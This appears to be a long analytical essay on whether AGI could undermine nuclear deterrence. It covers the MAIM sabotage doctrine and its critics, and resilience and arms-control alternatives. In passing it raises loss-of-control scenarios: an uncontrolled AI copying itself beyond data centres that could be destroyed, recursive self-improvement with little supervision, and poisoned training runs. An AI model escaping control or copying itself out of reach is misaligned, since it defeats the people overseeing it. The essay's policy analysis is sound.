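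The plan is dangerous because no single part has to be perfect. Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads. If the strike destroys 98 per cent of them, disrupted communications stop 50 per cent of the rest from being launched, and defences shoot down 90 per cent of those that are, an average of one warhead gets through. If those figures are instead 95, 25 and 75 per cent, about nine get through. Even in the first case, the attacker has about a two-in-three chance of losing at least one city.

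### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that debates about such plans can resemble Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone suggests that AGI could hack into a country's nuclear command system. The country could disconnect the system from outside networks, but then AGI might brainwash the officers who run it, or the country's leaders. If we assume AGI can do anything that physics allows, there are endless threats and no defences, and nothing is left to discuss. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere at once. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

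Fearon therefore looks for things that no intelligence could do, such as sending anything faster than light. Even a superintelligence could not predict which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out. It also could not predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists similar limits and concludes that a superintelligence would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful".

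Such limits may protect a country less than they seem to. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very capable AI is unlikely to break a hard limit and more likely to get around the assumptions behind it. An AI that couldn't predict the general's coin toss might still bribe the aide who carries the order, or cover every route.

The next step in Fearon's argument is harder to rebut. A disarming strike requires thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people to work as planned at almost the same time, and the attacker can never rehearse it against the real target. If 1,000 steps were all essential and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the strike would have only a 37 per cent chance of success, compared with 90 per cent if each step had a 99.99 per cent chance. Backup systems would improve these odds, but the attacker would have no good way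 of knowing which figure was right. A simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, and one mistaken assumption about the enemy's radar could make hundreds of steps fail together.

Finally, the defender can respond, often without AGI of its own. It can build decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its command networks more thoroughly. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because it fears American missile defences. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory and leave them there. Ukraine showed that such smuggling is possible by hiding drones deep inside Russia and using them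 to attack airfields.

Cost also often favours the nuclear power trying to preserve its ability to retaliate. In *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, smu160 puts the price of ten more interceptors at $750 million and says ten more warheads or decoys would cost a fraction of that. AI might make interceptors much cheaper, as pimpale expects, but it could also make decoys cheaper.

pimpale's answer is that countermeasures come too late if the defender doesn't know it needs them. An attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as data centres, for instance. If the attacker prepares openly instead, its better AI should let it improve its weapons faster than the defender can adapt. But secrecy works against the rest of the plan. It is difficult to launch 100,000 interceptors without alarming anyone, and an alarmed defender can send its submarines to sea and its launchers out of their garrisons.

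Some of the defender's options are themselves dangerous. A government that finds a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities may well go to war over it. Goldstein and Salib add that a threatened state might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. A weak state could also threaten to blow up its own stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. No missile shield could stop this, because the bombs would never have to leave the country, but it closely resembles Kahn's Doomsday Machine. Fearon makes a strong case that a determined state could keep its ability to retaliate, but it might have to accept a greater risk of accidental nuclear war.

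### Is the problem too hard to compute?

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the bolder argument that computer science gives reasons to think AI can't turn data from thousands of sensors into a complete picture of the battlefield. Many military planners expect that it will. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains two of Geist's reasons.

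One problem is that the data may be false, because sensors break and enemies plant misleading evidence. An analyst needs some theory about which data to ignore, and cannot test that theory with more data of the same doubtful quality.

The other reason is computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. If satellites spot 300 vehicles that could each be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Extra sensors rule out some combinations, but the computer must reconcile each new reading with all the others. Lin reports Geist's conclusion that this work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. An attacker would have to finish it before the launchers move.

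A problem with a huge number of combinations may still be easy, because a clever method might avoid checking them one by one. To argue that no such method exists, computer scientists usually rely on unproved conjectures, the best known of which is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. If the conjecture is true, no method whose running time grows that slowly can solve every case of the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete problems. According to a 1986 paper that smu160 cites, choosing the best interceptors to fire at each incoming warhead is NP-complete.

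The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture. It says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time, so each fixed increase in the problem's size multiplies the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Whether P equals NP remains open.

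How much this affects Geist's argument depends on which conjecture the argument needs, and neither Lin nor Fearon links it to a particular one. Fearon says that a related RAND paper, Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), discusses limits from both computational complexity and the laws of physics. The refutation does not affect the physical limits or make false data more reliable. It also does not affect an argument that needs only P ≠ NP, but any step that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis has lost its support.

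Even if the argument survives, fewer targets may be safe in practice. Suppose the number of steps needed to solve a problem of size n fell from 2ⁿ to 2^√n, and the attacker's computer could perform 10¹⁸ steps a second. A problem of size 2,500, which was infeasible before, would take about a thousandth of a second. One of size 10,000 would still take about 40,000 years. The defender would remain safe if it could make the problem large enough, perhaps with more decoys. The refutation is also a reason to trust limits that rest on unproved conjectures less than those that rest on well-tested physics.

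Geist's argument has more serious gaps, unrelated to the refutation. Lin points out that the hardness results apply only to the worst case, which real battlefields may rarely present. An approximate answer can also be far easier to compute than a perfect one. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) concedes that AI often copes with problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that some can't even be approximated well. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that appeals to complexity overlook how much a small advantage in intelligence can achieve.

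These objections are weaker here than in most uses of AI. A delivery company is happy with a route that is nearly the shortest, but an attacker that finds nearly all of its enemy's submarines may still lose, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The enemy is also trying to make the problem harder, and Geist expects AI to be particularly useful for this. Another review of the book, in Insight Turkey, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to confuse an attacker. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman imagines swarms of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

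### Hard, but perhaps not impossible

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect deterrence to hold, but with less confidence than Fearon. Winter-Levy says of Geist's claim about intractability, "I don't know if I would go that far". Their argument relies more on engineering and on cheap countermeasures available to the defender. Netting over roads can hide mobile launchers, and a recording of a submarine played underwater can mislead sonar. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, so an attacker may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are.

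Cutting a country's communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a response if its leaders were dead.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about a temporary window in which AI improves faster than a threatened state can adapt, either because AI progress is extremely fast or because the state's bureaucracy is slow. A rival would notice some advances, such as oceans filled with sensors, and have time to respond. But if AI suddenly made much better use of data that the United States already collects, China might see no change. Even then, the U.S. president would have to trust an AI system's output that located every Chinese weapon, and risk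 the country's survival on it being correct.

The president might accept a disarming strike that leaves some enemy weapons intact. Most academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. But US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Strategists and policymakers could therefore agree on what an AI can do and still disagree about whether it has undermined deterrence.

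### What would settle it?

Governments could test parts of this question. A navy could send its own submarines to sea with the best available decoys, give a separate team all its sensor data and the best AI, and count how many submarines the team finds. Armies could do the same with mobile launchers, and governments could test missile defences against large salvos that include decoys the operators have never seen. If the search teams and missile defences kept succeeding after the other side had had time to adapt, Fearon would have to reconsider his view.

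An attacker could not realistically rehearse a strike on every weapon at once against an enemy whose deceptions are secret. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that it can't test its malware on the real command network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The public would probably not hear about the most important results. A government that learned how to find every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders may go on believing that submarines are safe whether or not they are.

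As Mueller warns, states might well act on a false belief, but they probably would not launch a splendid first strike because of it. According to pimpale, a secret US government study found in 1983 that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not attack. Fearon thinks few leaders would ever see enough advantage in a first strike to justify the risk, and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

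A state that fears it may be unable to retaliate next year needs much less evidence before it acts. It might attack its rival's AGI project or prepare to launch its own missiles at the first warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for this reason. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could discourage first strikes but also encourage arms racing and aggressive spying. Both could happen at once, because the same uncertainty can make an attacker doubt its plan and the other side doubt its deterrent.

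## Can threats of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a strong motive to attack the AI project it fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., March 2025) proposes using that motive as a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI, and each would hold back because it expected sabotage. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

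### The escalation ladder

The proposal starts from the fear that a state with superintelligence would either dominate its rivals, whatever it had promised, or lose control of the system. It assumes that rivals could act before either happened, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

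The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. States begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model). Overt cyberattacks come next, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The target can give in at any rung. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help and designing their own successors.

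To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments discuss in advance which projects would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection, and avoid hardening them against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends MAIM and also says that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote more cautiously that they expected it to become the default. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts even this. He argues that MAIM can exist only if every major player takes superintelligence seriously and knows that another does too. Each must also expect that a rival would try to stop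 it, and that the attempt would either work or lead to total war.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney roughly estimates the odds that MAIM describes how states will behave, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will delay the American effort by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal guesses, but MAIM needs all three steps, and even at 80 per cent each the combined chance would be only 51 per cent.

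### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's society | To disrupt the rival's AI project |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What it must observe | Missiles in flight, or explosions | Progress inside a research project |
| What must survive an attack | Enough nuclear weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage, but not the AI projects |

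MAD deters by threatening punishment, while MAIM deters mainly by denial, because sabotage makes a bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed. This limits what a racing state has to lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in a RAND commentary on MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

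Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 and giving up at 0, and its project costs 5. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s) × 100 − 5, so the state will race unless s is above 95 per cent. If its rivals also threatened wider attacks that would do 50 worth of damage whether or not the project succeeded, any s above 45 per cent would deter it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, predicts this shift from denial (stopping the project) to punishment (threatening wider damage). Strategists often consider denial more stable, so the shift would make MAIM more dangerous as well as more effective.

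Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to divert money from research to protecting its project, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused every offer to negotiate, other states would also learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but deterrence would still have failed to prevent the race.

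Another difference is that AI attacks may be hard to trace. Wildeford and Delaney make this point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists clear attribution among the conditions that make MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. It can, but the escalation ladder is also meant to warn the rival government. If a training run fails and the developers blame a software bug, their government has received no warning. If Russia sabotages an American project and Washington blames China, it may retaliate against the wrong country.

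### Mazarr's charge

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." Nuclear peace rested on secure second strikes, which made a successful first strike impossible. MAIM requires both sides to be able and ready to carry out a successful first strike. In the earlier example of two missile forces, the equivalent would be for East and West to leave their missiles on open ground.

The comparison is not exact, because an attack on exposed missiles removes the victim's means of hitting back, while an attack on a data centre does not. The victim would still have its hackers and missiles and could sabotage the attacker's project in return, as a defender of the proposal pointed out in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay. Neither side would therefore gain much by going first.

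But this protection may not last. If a state's best hackers are AI systems running in the same data centres as its AI project, an attack on the project also disarms the state, and Ellsberg's warning about valuable but exposed weapons applies. Mazarr's charge therefore becomes stronger as AI systems become more capable, and so does the temptation to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD was only meant to explain MAIM. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definition it is closer to prevention, since a state that is about to build superintelligence may not be about to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, making sabotage self-defence. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas MAIM requires nuclear powers to threaten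 one another. Mazarr would prefer that these powers promise restraint and build resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also prioritises resilience.

### Where is the red line?

Unlike a missile launch, AI progress comes in many steps. Wildeford and Delaney warn of salami slicing, in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that AI tends to improve at many tasks at once, so a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers also often make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools.

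Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, but argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that no NATO country would shoot them down.

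These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but not that it can be vague about the event it is responding to. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but two governments might not agree that a recursion had begun. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents. A country could get very close to fully autonomous research but keep a few people approving decisions, and so never quite reach it.

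MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies could monitor these more easily, but banning them would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier red lines, and hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow the inspections needed to enforce them. MIRI calls a version of this argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is meant to secure them. Espionage can solve this problem only if it reveals enough to make the first threats believable.

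### How much can sabotage stop?

Mazarr doubts that the threat could physically be carried out, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects smaller attacks to cause only delay, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a corrupted model or cut the power when a virus starts to destroy their hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

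How long such an attack delays a country depends on how quickly its computing power is growing. If that power doubles every year, destroying 11 per cent of it sets the country back about two months, and destroying half sets it back a year. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so delaying the United States by a year would have more than erased its lead, unless someone had also sabotaged China.

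Sabotage that only causes delay can therefore still preserve a balance of power. But the saboteur would have to keep attacking, and its rival would probably do the same. MIRI's essay reports that in tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. In the exercises the essay's author had seen, even physical strikes never halted AI development. The sample is small, and the results depended on what the designers assumed about sabotage. The mutual slowdown resembles the sabotage equilibrium in Root's first game.

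Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could protect its project from sabotage only by spending time and effort it needs for the race, and that powerful states could block its supply of chips for months or years. Zvi isn't sure that well-funded saboteurs could delay a project by even a few months, or that a few months would matter. Sabotage will probably also get harder for humans as AI systems do more of the research and check it for errors. Unlike a nuclear missile, the AI would then be helping to defend the project that built it.

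### Would a state dare to attack?

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might be too afraid of nuclear war to attack an American AI project, even by cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same nuclear policy to show that vague threats work. If such threats do work, they will also deter some of the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

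The safest attacks for a state to make are also the least likely to stop its rival. A covert cyberattack might delay the rival by only weeks or months. Delaney thinks the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the United States could set AI development back by years, but few leaders would expect the war to end there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that AI could improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage stops working. MAIM would then rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

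Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that frightened states would consider attacking one another even if no one had proposed a doctrine, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give them alternatives to all-out war. They also expect attitudes to change, since MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

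The defence works for the escalation ladder and for talks about red lines. It works less well for the advice to leave data centres exposed, because leaving them exposed is a choice that makes an attack easier. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They admit this is risky, but it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

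A state might still carry out its threat if the alternative looked worse or it was already at war. Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan. However, a threat that is believable mainly during a war does little to deter a peacetime race.

### Finishing before the saboteurs arrive

Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The threat of sabotage would then give that state a reason to hurry. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers the extreme case described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. MIRI also worries that recursive AI improvement could happen too fast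 for any response.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years. Suppose spies need three months to confirm that one has begun, and saboteurs need another month to stop it. They would have eight months to spare in a year-long recursion, but a three-month recursion would produce superintelligence before they could stop it. No government can know in advance how long a recursion will take, and one that fears a short recursion will want to act on weaker evidence.

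Acting early raises the chance of attacking a harmless project. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Arnold also describes a spiral like the one in Schelling's burglar story, which could lead a government that is close to superintelligence to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, and they again propose inspections. But a government that fears a recursion lasting only a few months has little time to negotiate them.

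### Is the threat more credible if states fear misaligned AI?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would alarm even a country's allies, because people would barely supervise the AI while it designed its successors. This gives states a reason for sabotage regardless of a rival's intentions. Beijing might believe a promise from Washington never to use superintelligence against China, but the promise would be worthless if Washington could not control the system.

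The fear also makes a state accept a higher risk of nuclear war to stop its rival, so a government that held this fear could make a more believable threat. But it would have to show that the fear was sincere, most obviously by holding back its own project. A government that races towards superintelligence while threatening to bomb others for the same recklessness looks as though it just wants to win. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a joint slowdown.

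Leaders also have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Many who accept that it would bring power may think that their engineers, or the rival's, can control it. MAIM can work even if leaders disagree about control, since fear of domination by a rival may be enough. But then the threat is only as strong as that fear, and a state that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent is less afraid of being dominated.

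When MAIM succeeds, it addresses misalignment by gaining time. Delaney measures the value of a slowdown partly by how much it improves researchers' chances of learning to align superintelligence, but the extra time doesn't solve the problem by itself. There is also no obvious project to sabotage if people lose control gradually, across many systems at once.

Sabotage could even make an accident more likely. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models. That could persuade a careful government to stop, but one that kept racing might end up with a model whose behaviour neither side understood, and with less time to test it. One advantage of keeping data centres exposed to attack is that people could still destroy them if an AI got out of control, provided it had not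 copied itself elsewhere.

### What rivals can see

Deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on intelligence about other countries' AI, and the best-known test of that intelligence is discouraging. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them, according to a report in The Cipher Brief that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers. DeepSeek credited much of its success to better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. A secret project would be even harder to detect, because it would not publish its model as DeepSeek did.

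Since then, researchers have studied more closely what a government could see. Buildings are the easiest thing to spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images for finding hidden data centres, especially when inspectors can follow up. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could train a model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably be good at spotting the construction but much worse at finding the finished site. A data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier to set up.

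Electricity use may not reveal a hidden AI data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply without a grid connection. A country could also divide the chips among thirteen 10-megawatt sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and notes that the load alone does not show whether a site is being used for AI. Sensors that detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspected site, particularly an underground one, but are not useful for searching a whole country.

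Splitting training across many smaller clusters makes it less efficient, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that this approach is increasingly successful. Whistleblowers and records of who owns each chip would still be useful if developers trained this way. These studies describe what should be possible, but none shows how well American or Chinese spies actually perform.

They also deal mostly with finding computers, whereas MAIM requires a government to know what the computers are doing. To learn that, a state would need people inside the project or access to its files. Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task, because American companies are poorly protected and Chinese ones work closely with a secretive state. Americans can test the models that many Chinese companies publish, but they learn little about the private ones.

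Neither government shows much sign of having adopted MAIM. MIRI asked in 2025 why, if the logic was so compelling, states weren't already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Covert sabotage might be happening, but a deterrent works only if the state it is meant to deter knows about it, and Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking this way. American officials believed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

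## Can resilience, reassurance or arms control keep the approach to AGI stable?

Strategists usually credit three developments with calming the nuclear rivalry after the early 1960s. Missiles in silos and submarines could survive an attack, satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers, and from 1972 the two governments signed treaties limiting weapons that each could monitor on the other side. None of these required a threat of sabotage. Analysts at RAND and elsewhere are now looking for an AGI counterpart to each.

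### What has to survive

Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy for a world in which states race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to knock out and to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appear. They do not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

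According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique of the strategy, the measures include hardening, duplicating and dispersing infrastructure and protecting key staff. The strategy would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for rivals' dangerous uses of AI.

Mazarr calls a similar proposal Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, and invest enough that neither falls decisively behind. Resilience is the most important part. For the AI industry, it means hiding and dispersing some facilities, hardening others, defending them against hackers and missiles, and keeping spares. For the rest of society, it means better-protected infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, and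 practice running essential services when their normal systems fail.

Dispersing data centres can limit the damage from an attack. Suppose a rival can destroy five data centres before anyone stops it. A country with all its AI computing power in five sites would lose everything, while a country with the same power spread evenly over fifty sites would lose a tenth. If that power normally doubles every year, losing a tenth sets the country back by about eight weeks.

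This protects against missiles but much less against hackers, because all fifty sites may run the same software, so one malicious update could reach them all. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that an attacker can choose whichever weak point the defender has left. Mueller also expects private companies, which own most of the American AI industry, to resist paying for protection they don't think they need.

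A missile that survives an attack gives the victim a way to retaliate, but a surviving data centre does not by itself. Mazarr wants the victim to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", which in practice would mostly be ones that states already have, such as missiles, hackers and sanctions. The prospect of damage to its own AI industry may not be enough to deter an attacker. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might welcome such an exchange, as a chess player would gladly trade a rook for a queen.

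Both strategies depend on having time to adapt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, so that no one can gain total dominance at any single moment. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a country that withstands the transition may only be delaying its irrelevance. How bad that would be depends on whether its nuclear deterrent still works.

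The blog critique also says Rideout contradicts itself by doubting that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications of AI. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because some applications, such as thousands of interceptors in orbit, are much easier to see than a breakthrough in a laboratory. But Rideout has no good answer to invisible applications, such as better software for finding submarines.

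### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into three groups. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or make peace more attractive to the rival (inducement). An invented example shows how they work together. Suppose a covert attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, success is worth 100 to the attacker, and the attempt costs 1. If the victim identifies the attacker, it retaliates and does 50 worth of damage. The attack is worth trying when

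chance of success × gain > cost + chance of being identified × punishment

The attacker's expected gain is 20, so the victim can deter the attack only if it has a good enough chance of finding out who did it:

| The victim's other measures | Chance of identification needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Hardening halves the chance of success | 18% |
| Reassurance halves the attacker's gain | 18% |
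| Both | 8% |

Without any threat of punishment, the victim would have to push an attack's chance of success below 1 per cent to deter it. Mueller points out that denial is a weak deterrent when an attack costs almost nothing, and hacking is often cheap. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less harm than a missile strike, but the harm from several could still add up. Better ways of tracing attacks would make punishment more credible and, unlike new missiles, would not threaten anyone.

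A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable as a response to a huge attack but not to a small one, and nobody knows exactly how large the attack must be. Putting likely targets near civilians can make the threat more believable, because an attack would be harder to ignore. This conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to build data centres far from cities, which would be safer for civilians.

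Inducement matters because a state weighs an attack against what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. In 1941, Japan's leaders attacked the much stronger United States because they thought the alternative was worse. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might feel the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The United States could offer reassurance through joint research between companies, more openness about AI projects, or deliberately leaving some infrastructure exposed. Rewards work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. But an unidentified saboteur would keep its rewards, so inducement also depends partly on attribution.

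China may need less dissuading than this suggests. Its leaders might be content to let American companies build AGI first, and then to copy what those companies learn and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American laboratories and would have no reason to wreck them.

The three approaches can also conflict. A state cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but can improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller favours measures that avoid these conflicts, especially resilience, since spare capacity gives a state little extra power to attack.

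All these calculations depend on leaders' beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong. In six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots game, Smith and colleagues found that players' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first shaped how seriously they considered destabilising options. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising that AGI will transform everything. Foreign leaders would also pay more attention to American spending than to American speeches that play down AGI.

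### Would a faster race be safer?

If beliefs matter this much, states may be most at risk when they know least about each other. Sarah Kreps uses this reasoning in the RAND and Perry World House collection to argue for a faster and more open race. In a long "pre-AGI zone", she suggests, governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend, and precautions look like preparations for attack.

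Suppose this uncertainty carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is then about 18 per cent over twenty years and about 5 per cent over five. Hurrying to cut the period from twenty years to five would therefore be worthwhile if it added less than about 13 percentage points to the risk of some other disaster. Miles Brundage, who fears corner-cutting, expects hurrying to add a great deal to that risk.

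The two also assumed very different timetables. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage was forecasting it by the end of 2027, at least for work done on a computer. On Brundage's timetable, hurrying could save little time, and there is much less time for safety work than on Kreps's.

Kreps's example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The bomb existed throughout those years, so getting it sooner would not have ended the uncertainty. The uncertainty eased as satellites improved and both sides gained forces that could survive an attack. The example therefore supports openness and resilience much better than it supports speed.

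Under Kreps's plan for openness, companies would publish test results and governments could track how much computing power each project used without seeing its code. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction. Mueller, like Fearon, doubts that AGI will predict decisions to go to war well, partly because there have been relatively few wars to learn from. A race may also make companies and governments more secretive, since each discovery is worth more to a competitor. If so, states could not have both the speed and the openness that Kreps wants.

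Mazarr finds the same slow approach reassuring, because if AI advances gradually and no single step is decisive, a government has little reason to risk a war over any one step. This holds only if governments can see that the steps are small, so Mazarr's argument, like Kreps's, depends on governments having better information about their rivals.

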